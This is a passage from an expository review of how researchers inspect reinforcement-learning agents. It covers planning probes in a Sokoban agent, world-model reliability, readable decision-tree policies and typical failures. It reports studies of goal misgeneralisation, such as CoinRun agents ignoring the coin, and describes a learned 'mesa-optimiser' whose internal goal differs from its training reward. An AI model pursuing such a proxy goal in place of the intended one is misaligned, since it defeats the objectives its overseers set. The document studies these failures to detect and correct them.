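where g is the list of numbers in one part of the network and w_k is a list of weights learned from examples. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading.

An accurate reading shows that the information is present, but the agent may not use it. Suppose an agent that always walks left in the corridor receives the cell number as input. A probe could probably read the number from the network's activity, even though the number has no effect on what the agent does. To check whether an agent uses a fact, researchers change the activity, for instance by adding w_k to g so that the probe reads k, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If they changed the encoded cell number from 1 to 5, this agent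 would still walk left.

### A model-free agent that behaves like a planner

The most thorough work of this kind is on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary model-free algorithm to train an agent called DRC to play Sokoban. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick.

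Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects on behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and improve when given more time to think. DRC did all three:

| Agent | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a standard image network | 14% | 96% |
| I2A, a network built to simulate ahead | 21% | 84% |

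DRC trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it had to wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board didn't change during the wait, so the gain came from extra computation. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve with extra time.

Explicit search still had an advantage on the hardest levels. A larger DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in 10 hours.

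### Finding the plan

These results could also come from a large collection of rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They required evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to choose actions.

They probed for two concepts at every square of the board:

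- Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both concepts describe the future, so the correct labels are known only after the agent finishes the level. The probes predicted these labels far more accurately from the agent's memory than from the board. A probe could predict what would happen on a square from the memory for that square alone. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, usually with a few errors.

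Bush and colleagues found that the agent extended these routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, often working on several at once. In some levels, it first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the routes matched its later moves more and more closely over the 15 extra ticks this gave it.

To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the "never" vector to the memory of squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Interventions in the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box. Random vectors of similar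 size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well, which is also consistent with planning. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists mainly of selected examples.

### Predicting a move is easier than controlling it

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a DRC agent on hard levels that hadn't been designed for the experiment. Their probe for box directions predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also measured how often changing a probe's reading changed the agent's action accordingly:

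| Probe | Prediction score (F1) | Average effect on actions | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Under the best-case measure, an intervention counts as successful if at least one of the alternative choices works without causing an obvious dead end. The probe for the next box predicted more accurately than the probe for the agent's direction, but changing its reading rarely affected the agent. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses the information the probe predicts.

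The low figure for agent direction also contrasts with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues found. They used hand-made levels and changed the memory along an entire route at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed it only at the current square, so the rest of the memory could still hold the old plan. Once the researchers stopped pushing the agent towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

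Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible move. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests it had learned to give itself more time to plan.

They doubted, though with low confidence, that this planning was search in the strict sense of comparing several plans by their predicted value. They found no sign of a stored value for each plan, and the levels where extra thinking helped were not the ones where a standard search program had to examine more positions.

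### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went beyond probes and traced the weights that build the plan. The agent's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from that square. Removing the information stored in these path channels caused a 57.6% drop in the solve rate, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels removed doesn't fully explain the difference.

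The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the agent, boxes and targets.
2. It extends each piece square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and prefers to continue straight.
3. It puts negative numbers at obstacles. These spread back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets another route develop.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

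In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections through which the routes compete, and both routes stayed active. They also multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths, and an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 level. The predictable results of these edits are strong evidence that the researchers understood this part of the network.

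The weights that extend paths encode where a move leads, so the agent has learned part of a world model. The agent still counts as model-free because that label describes only how people built and trained it.

The competition between paths also partly resolves the earlier doubt about search. The agent does choose between alternatives, but the strength of a path isn't an estimate of its total reward. During training, the agent lost 0.1 reward for each step, yet longer paths aren't weaker in its memory. Short paths tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing effect to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Its internal goal differs slightly from the training reward, though the difference is harmless here.

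The main findings held in four more networks with different random seeds, but 21 of the 96 channels remained unexplained. DRC is also unusually easy to study, because positions in its memory correspond to positions on the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

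### When must an agent contain a world model?

The Sokoban studies found part of a world model in one kind of network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have a world model, and that anyone can recover it from the agent's choices without looking at its weights.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal as well as the state. A goal can be a chain of up to n subgoals, such as "reach cell 1, then cell 5", or a choice between several chains. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. If n is greater than 1, then

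|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The recovery method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. In a slippery corridor, for example, the goal could be to slip either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times, with a different first action required for each option. A competent agent chooses the more likely option. Varying the threshold of 30 until the agent's choice switches gives an estimate of how often a step slips.

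With δ at 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.24 for chains of 11 subgoals and 0.07 for chains of 101. For a rare event with probability 0.01, the bound at 101 subgoals is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A capable agent can therefore model rare events poorly, including dangerous ones.

The theorem's conditions exclude many ordinary agents. It doesn't apply to DQN and PPO agents as they are usually trained, because they learn to maximise one fixed reward and have no goals to vary. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step. The environment must be finite, fully observed and unchanging, with every state reachable from every other. The corridor fails this last condition because its exits end the episode. A later paper,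 *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to partially observed environments.

The method can work even when an agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goal chains the agents had learned to reach.

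Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, since such agents have to learn a world model anyway. Their claim is about what an agent must know, so it doesn't rule out model-free training. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans with its world model or where the network stores it. The method recovers how the environment really works, which may differ from any predictions the agent makes internally.

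### Watching a world model's predictions

An agent with an explicit world model seems easier to inspect. Some models can turn their predictions into images, so people can see what the agent predicts will happen. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tested how reliable these predictions are in five agents: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. All five alternate between collecting real experience, updating the world model and improving the policy with predicted rollouts.

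In the first test, a separate PPO agent trained on real Pong chose the actions, and each world model generated the frames. The rollouts contained obvious errors: the ball vanished in DreamerV3's, the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's, the ball bounced incorrectly off a paddle in TWISTER's, the ball reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's, and the paddle didn't respond to actions in STORM's. The rollouts looked consistent when each agent's original policy chose the actions, so anyone who watched only those would have missed the errors.

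The second test froze each world model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it and tried that policy in the real game. Pong scores range from −21 to 21:

| Agent | Original policy | Policy trained in the frozen model | Atari games with a lower score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | Not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
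| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

STORM's original policy nearly always beat its opponent, while the policy trained in its frozen world model lost every point. DIAMOND was not run on the full set of games because it needed about 17 days of computing per game. Each result comes from a single training seed, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the same pattern across so many games is harder to attribute to chance.

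The study suggests that these agents don't need a world model that is a complete simulator. During normal training, the model mainly predicts situations close to those the current policy encounters, and new real experience keeps correcting it. If this explains the gap, freezing the model partway through training should harm a policy that continues to learn. The explanation seems only partial, because freezing harmed the policy in DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, but the effect was weaker in TWISTER, absent in Simulus, and showed no steady trend in STORM.

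Another possible cause is that the ball gets too little weight in training because it covers so few pixels. The researchers added a penalty for reconstructing the ball badly and compared world models trained with and without it on the same recorded play. For four of the agents, policies trained on images from the improved models scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher. STORM stayed at −21, which makes sense because its main fault was ignoring actions. Even the best of these policies averaged only −1.0, and the method required people to identify the ball as important.

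### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

A policy trained from scratch may behave very differently from the one that collected the world model's data. He, Moerland and colleagues measured how this affects the model's predictions (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023). They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the total the agent would really receive.

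MuZero's predictions for its own policy were accurate over a few steps, but the errors grew over longer sequences and were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors when predicting the results of the agent's later, better policies. Such errors limit planning, because search can't identify a better policy if the model predicts its rewards wrongly. In these tests, MuZero's model was not fully value-equivalent even for its own policy, although it is meant to be.

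He and colleagues then let MuZero search without guidance from its policy network. They also replaced its learned value estimates with predicted rollouts, so that the result depended more directly on the world model. This search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked to some extent in the cart task, but much less well than a search using the true dynamics.

Search guided by the policy network chose better actions than the network alone in the cart and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. This guidance keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues suspect that much of the model's benefit comes from helping the network represent values and policies, as in the model-free agents that learn to predict. They studied only MuZero, in three deterministic tasks, so agents that also learn to reconstruct images may behave differently.

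### Does a visible world model explain the agent's choices?

What we can learn from an agent's world model depends on how the agent uses it. DreamerV3 doesn't look ahead when it acts, so a predicted rollout shows the kind of experience its policy trained on, but not the calculation behind a particular move. A world model can also be a misleading guide to how well an agent plays. In Pong, STORM played better than its world model would suggest.

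MuZero's search directly affects its moves, so a record of the search partly explains them. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested how much an agent's internal information helps to predict all of its next five actions. The plans of MuZero and Thinker, another agent with an explicit world model, clearly helped. The results were less clear for DRC and for an agent with no known planning ability. MuZero's hidden states have no built-in translation into images or named facts, so a person can see which actions the search tried and what rewards MuZero predicted, but not what it predicted would happen on the screen.

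Researchers can also probe a world model's states, but accurate probe readings don't guarantee that the model is useful. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), probes read the true state almost equally well from four versions of a world model, but the success rate of planning with those versions ranged from 49.3% to 92.7% on a simulated pushing task. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) also concludes that current training objectives don't produce faithful models of how an environment changes.

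Interventions like those in Sokoban would provide stronger evidence. *RolloutFaith* (2026) points out that earlier tests of world models didn't track how a one-time change to an internal state affected later predictions. A test that does this can show whether the model uses a piece of information to predict. To explain an action by DreamerV3, researchers would also have to test its policy network, which receives the same latent state but may rely on different parts of it.

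## Can people read a symbolic agent?

Researchers had to train probes and edit the Sokoban agent's memory to find out what it was planning. With a symbolic agent, they can start by reading the policy. Reading it can expose faults that saliency maps miss, but only if the policy is small enough to follow and the reader understands what its inputs represent.

### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

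SCoBots provide the strongest case for readable agents. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed them to make a decision in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, position, size and colour.
2. A fixed set of functions calculates relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
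3. A decision tree chooses an action from the properties and relations.

The tree receives only these named concepts, so it can't use anything else on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network on the concepts with PPO, then used VIPER to copy the network into the tree.

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent. The researchers followed the tree's decisions and found that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle always follows the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the height of the ball and that of the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue.

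To test this interpretation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of neural PPO agents that had learned from images. Saliency maps of the neural agents had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that plays properly. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that such maps mislead viewers into thinking the agent attends to everything relevant. The tree shows which objects affect the action, as the maps do, and also which relation between them matters.

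### What the correction cost

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The retrained agent had to follow the ball, and it could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

| Agent | Pong score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SCoBot, original | 17.2 | 7 h 41 min |
| SCoBot, corrected | 17.5 | 5 h 42 min |
| Neural PPO agent | 16.4 | 10 h 55 min |

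The correction changed the scores too little to matter. Training was faster partly because people had also removed other concepts they considered irrelevant. The training times also depend on software that reads object positions from the game's memory, which takes much less computation than finding them in an image.

The correction still required a new training run and someone who knew what to remove. It also took away the information the agent needs to aim away from the opponent. The agent instead wins with steep shots that are hard to return.

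People chose the concepts separately for each of nine games, and their choices didn't always help. In Seaquest, this guidance raised the SCoBot's score from 1,055 to 2,411, but in Boxing the score fell from 97.1 to 69.0. For Skiing, the researchers added a reward based on the player's distance from the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. When they also added a reward for speed, the agent scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for a human. Named concepts make corrections easy to write, but people still have to check how each correction changes the agent's behavior.

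### What "readable" can mean

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "readable": how easily a person can work out a single action by hand, and how easily they can read the whole policy.

VIPER's 769-node tree for Atari Pong contains 384 tests. If the tree were perfectly balanced, a person would need at most nine of them to find the action for a given state, but would have to read all 384 to know the whole policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that one can always extract the rules behind a deep VIPER tree's action, but doesn't count such trees as interpretable, because people can't do the calculations themselves.

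User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used measures that don't need people. The time a computer takes to choose one action stood in for the first meaning, and the size of the policy in bytes stood in for the second. Before measuring, they rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time. Without this step, small and large policies of the same type looked almost equally readable, because library code hid most of the computation.

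They applied these measures to about 40,000 policies copied from neural agents. The copies were linear formulas, small neural networks, ordinary decision trees and trees whose tests combine several inputs. Trees chose actions faster than networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and score was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong.

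The number of inputs mattered a great deal. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, where 20 numbers describe the state, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The guided SCoBot scored 2,411 in Seaquest, above the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues required to count the game as solved. This suggests that removing irrelevant inputs can help, although the two studies may have used different game settings.

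Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean. A test on an unnamed number takes the same time and about the same space as a test on the height of a ball.

### Tests with people

Most user studies ask people to predict what a policy will do. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave participants a policy for balancing a pole on a cart and asked for its action in five situations. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) asked participants to predict the acceleration and lane changes of driving policies. These participants found decision trees and written paragraphs easier to simulate and quicker to check than neural networks, and rated them more interpretable.

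People's ratings of a format don't always match how well they perform with it. In a study of 231 people, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that participants predicted an agent's decisions more accurately from a tree than from text, but rated one of the text versions as more useful. Participants with more computer science experience were more inclined to prefer trees and programs. A policy that engineers find readable may therefore be less readable to the people who have to work with it.

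### What a tree lets people prove

A symbolic policy can also be easier for a computer to check. Bastani and colleagues proved that their repaired tree never loses at toy Pong from any starting position where the ball is in the upper half of the screen and moving vertically by at least one unit per step. They showed that the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps. The same result then applies again from there, so the game never ends.

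Within each region of the state space, both the tree and the game follow linear formulas. The researchers could therefore write the claim as a set of linear inequalities and use a logic solver to search for a starting position that violates it. The solver finished in under five seconds and found none. This result covers infinitely many starting positions, which no number of test games could do.

Their other proofs are narrower:

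| Task | What they proved | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | The action stays the same if each input changes by up to a certain amount, between 0.5 and 2.8 depending on the state | Covers five states, and doesn't show that the action is right |
| Pole on a moving cart | The pole stays up | Covers the first ten steps, with simplified physics |
| Pole on a cart, balancing | The system settles at its goal | Covers starts close to the goal, with approximate physics |

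The balancing task also shows why proofs are useful even when the score is perfect. The neural agent and the tree copied from it both earned the maximum reward, which only required keeping the pole above a certain height, but neither was stable in the sense of settling at the goal. Bastani and colleagues had to copy a different controller that had a stability guarantee to get a tree they could prove stable.

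For Atari Pong, each check of the tree took less than 2.9 seconds. The same kind of check on a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Kohler and colleagues caution against reading much into this comparison because the two checks used very different software. In their own tests on neural networks, checking time rose steeply with network size. Small networks can also be practical to check, so the advantage of trees depends partly on keeping the trees small.

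All these proofs assume that the numbers describing the state are correct, so they don't cover errors made by a camera or image network. The proofs about losing, falling and stability also hold only as far as the supplied physics matches the real system.

### What reading the rules can miss

Readable rules may depend on a perception network that nobody can read. In an extreme example from *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), the decision tree for Ms. Pacman uses 16 unnamed features from an image network, with tests such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A person can follow these tests to the correct action without knowing whether feature 13 represents a ghost, a wall or something else, so success at predicting actions doesn't guarantee understanding. The paper's tree for landing a spacecraft is much clearer because its inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle.

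SCoBots partly address this problem by naming every object, so people can compare the list with the screen. To simulate imperfect perception, Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss 5% of objects and shifted positions by a few pixels. The agents still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents chose actions with a neural network instead of a tree. Random errors may do less damage than consistent ones, such as always mistaking an enemy for a diver.

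Trees can also grow too large to read. VIPER's tree for controlling a simulated running cheetah has 9,757 nodes. Giving a tree more useful concepts as inputs can make it smaller. An ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it needs many tests on the separate heights of a ball and a paddle to work out which is higher. If the vertical distance between them is an input, one test is enough. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as this distance from SCoBots, the tree-based agents got worse in six of nine games. Agents with a neural action selector got noticeably worse in only one, since a network can calculate the relations itself.

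A copied tree can also mislead people who use it to explain the original network, because it can usually choose the same action and still perform much worse. In the spacecraft task, one of Qian and colleagues' trees chose the same action as a DQN agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A different readable copy, based on logistic regression, agreed in only 73% of states but earned almost twice the DQN agent's return. Agreement and return can differ this much because agreement counts every state equally, even though a few wrong actions near the ground can decide the landing.

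The usual solution is to use the tree in place of the network. Its rules then describe the policy that acts, and any proof applies to that policy. But a fault in the tree may not exist in the network, as with the missed balls in toy Pong, and a proof that the tree is safe doesn't show that the network is safe. Some methods produce much closer copies. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) extracts logical rules from a specially designed neural policy, and the rules' action probabilities match the policy's to three decimal places. Its tests used small tasks such as Blackjack and a taxi game. The extracted rules ran so slowly that the researchers scored the neural version instead.

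Missing concepts are the hardest faults to see. SCoBots have no concept for the layout of a maze, which matters in Ms. Pacman. A rule for moving away from the nearest ghost could look sensible even if a wall made that ghost harmless. Adding the concept is straightforward once someone knows it is missing, but the rules don't show that it is. Even in Pong, the tree showed that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, but the researchers had to study the opponent's movements to learn why this worked. People therefore still need to change the game and watch the agent, even when they can read its rules.

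### How much performance readability costs

How much performance a tree loses depends strongly on the task. In the Atari games Ms. Pacman and RoadRunner, Qian and colleagues' trees earned about 99 to 103% of the return of the DQN and PPO agents they copied. In the spacecraft task, a tree copied from a PPO agent earned 81.8% of that agent's return.

*Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns a set of weighted rules directly from reward rather than by copying. A neural network estimates values during training, but the rules choose the actions. The agent matched or exceeded representative neural and symbolic agents in seven environments.

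Papernotes' summary of the paper gives the calculation. Each action a receives a total

f_a(s) = Σ w_j q_j(s)

where q_j is 1 if the conditions of rule j hold in state s and 0 if they don't, and w_j is the weight of the rule. The agent then turns the totals into probabilities. If "left" has a total of 1.1 and "right" has 0.1, it goes left with a probability of 0.73. About 12 rules per action worked best for balancing a pole on a cart. Fewer rules left some situations uncovered, and more rules fitted noise.

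With two actions, a person would have to check 24 rules to work out one decision. In a similar task, one of VIPER's trees earned a perfect score with a single test. The scores Papernotes lists also suggest that the rules work better in some tasks than in others. The agent did best on two tasks about heating and cooling buildings, but in the Postman task it scored 27.1, while the neural agent Rainbow scored 34.7.

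*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEXUS, which uses rules only for high-level choices. In Seaquest, the rules make the submarine surface if its oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Otherwise, it fights nearby enemies or, if there are none, rescues any available diver. Each of these three skills has its own neural network, which controls the submarine's movements. In a more flexible version, the rules only narrow down the skills, and another network chooses among those that remain.

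| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules narrow the choice | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

The comparison favours NEXUS because NUDGE's rules choose the movements directly. With NEXUS, a person can read why the submarine surfaces but not how it avoids a shark on the way up. Emunds and colleagues haven't yet tested how well people understand these agents.

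NEXUS's scores were competitive with neural agents' scores. In Seaquest, it earned more reward and rescued more divers, and in Kangaroo it got further through the level. All the agents received the same kind of object lists, so better perception can't explain the result. But NEXUS also had a separate reward for each skill. A language model wrote these rewards and the rules from the game's manual, and people then had to check the code and adjust it where necessary.

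## How does each kind typically go wrong?

The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. Readable and neural agents both learned it, and neither had a world model. An agent with a learned world model can also fail by acting on the model's false predictions. Correct hand-written rules avoid this problem, but the agent can still apply them to a false description of the world.

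### Competent play towards the wrong goal

An agent can also learn a shortcut instead of its intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their skills under new conditions but act as if they had been trained for a different goal. They distinguish this from capability failures, where the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. Goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous, because a skilled agent can reach bad states that a less capable one would never reach.

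Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained PPO agents from screen images on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places and tested the agents with no further training. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

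The agent was meant to get the coin, but in every training level going right earned the same reward. Training therefore gave it no reason to prefer the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a program that moved right, up-right or down-right at random got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Although the agent's behaviour on the training levels would have looked correct, in one test level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

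Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value network, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The value network gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to go right even though the value network had learned to favour the wall. An agent's value estimates can therefore be a poor guide to what its policy will do.

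### Separating the goal from its substitutes

Training on 100,000 levels did not prevent the failure, because the coin was at the end of every level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

This remedy is easy to apply once someone knows which two things to separate, but those are hard to predict. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in their own mazes to reach one object, or two different objects in successive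 stages, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Here shape generally mattered more than colour, and a preference learned in the first stage often survived the second.

The agents' choices were also surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together.

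Another remedy is to train the agent to minimise its worst regret across levels rather than maximise its average reward. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on a level. If only a few levels separate the coin from the wall, an agent can do badly on them and still earn a high average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of the levels, although they did not always find the policy that minimises this regret. They also need training levels in which the intended goal and the mistaken one require different behaviour.

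A world model trained on the same CoinRun levels would face the same ambiguity, and could link the reward to the wall as the value network did. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents that plan towards their own targets can also choose wrong ones, and that adding a component to reject bad targets reduces the problem.

### How small prediction errors add up

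A learned world model feeds each prediction into the next, so a small error can affect every later prediction. The simulation lemma gives the standard bound on how much damage such errors can do.

Suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly. For every state and action, it assigns at most a fraction ε of the probability to the wrong next states. Fix a policy, and let V be its true value, V̂ its value in the model, and D the largest gap between them in any state. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

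V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V̂(s′)

where P and P̂ are the true and predicted probabilities of the next state under the policy. The first sum averages the gaps at the next step, so it contributes at most γD. In the second, the model moves a fraction ε of the probability between states whose values differ by at most 1 / (1 − γ), the value of earning 1 forever. Therefore

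D ≤ γD + γε / (1 − γ)

D ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 9,900 at a discount of 0.99 and 90 at a discount of 0.9. One 1 / (1 − γ) appears because the model can be wrong at every step, and the other because each error can affect all later rewards.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this limit is too pessimistic for larger errors. It counts a new misplaced fraction ε at every step, which soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. They derived the exact worst case by tracking how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At a discount of 0.99, where no value can exceed 100, the two limits are:

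| One-step error ε | Standard limit on the value error | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

Two states are enough to produce the worst case. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, the agent has a probability ε at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. An ε of 0.01 halves the predicted value.

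Real models often do better than this, because in some environments errors shrink instead of growing. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that error fell over time in a task with a spinning object, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. In the same tests, the model MoSim was accurate at first, but its error grew exponentially with rollout length, while the errors of three other models grew much less.

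Training also affects how far a model's predictions drift from reality. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared predictions for simulated robot tasks. One type of model began to deviate substantially after 50 steps in several rollouts, and by step 100 its predictions for three long tasks were severely corrupted. A model trained to limit this drift stayed closer to the real sequence, and longer rollouts then improved the policy. As with the vanishing balls in predicted games of Pong, each frame in a drifting sequence follows plausibly from the last, but the sequence departs from what would really happen.

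### Why a planner finds the mistakes

The bound holds for every policy, including one that exploits the model's errors, so it also limits how much return is lost by planning with the model. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound. But a planner tends to run into larger errors than a typical policy, because it picks the plan with the highest predicted return, which favours plans whose return the model overestimates.

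Suppose every available plan is truly worth 1, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will have a predicted value of about 1.31, and the best-looking of 1,000 will have one of about 1.65, but the chosen plan will still be worth 1. More search therefore makes the prediction less trustworthy. If the overrated plans are also worse than the others, more search lowers the real return too.

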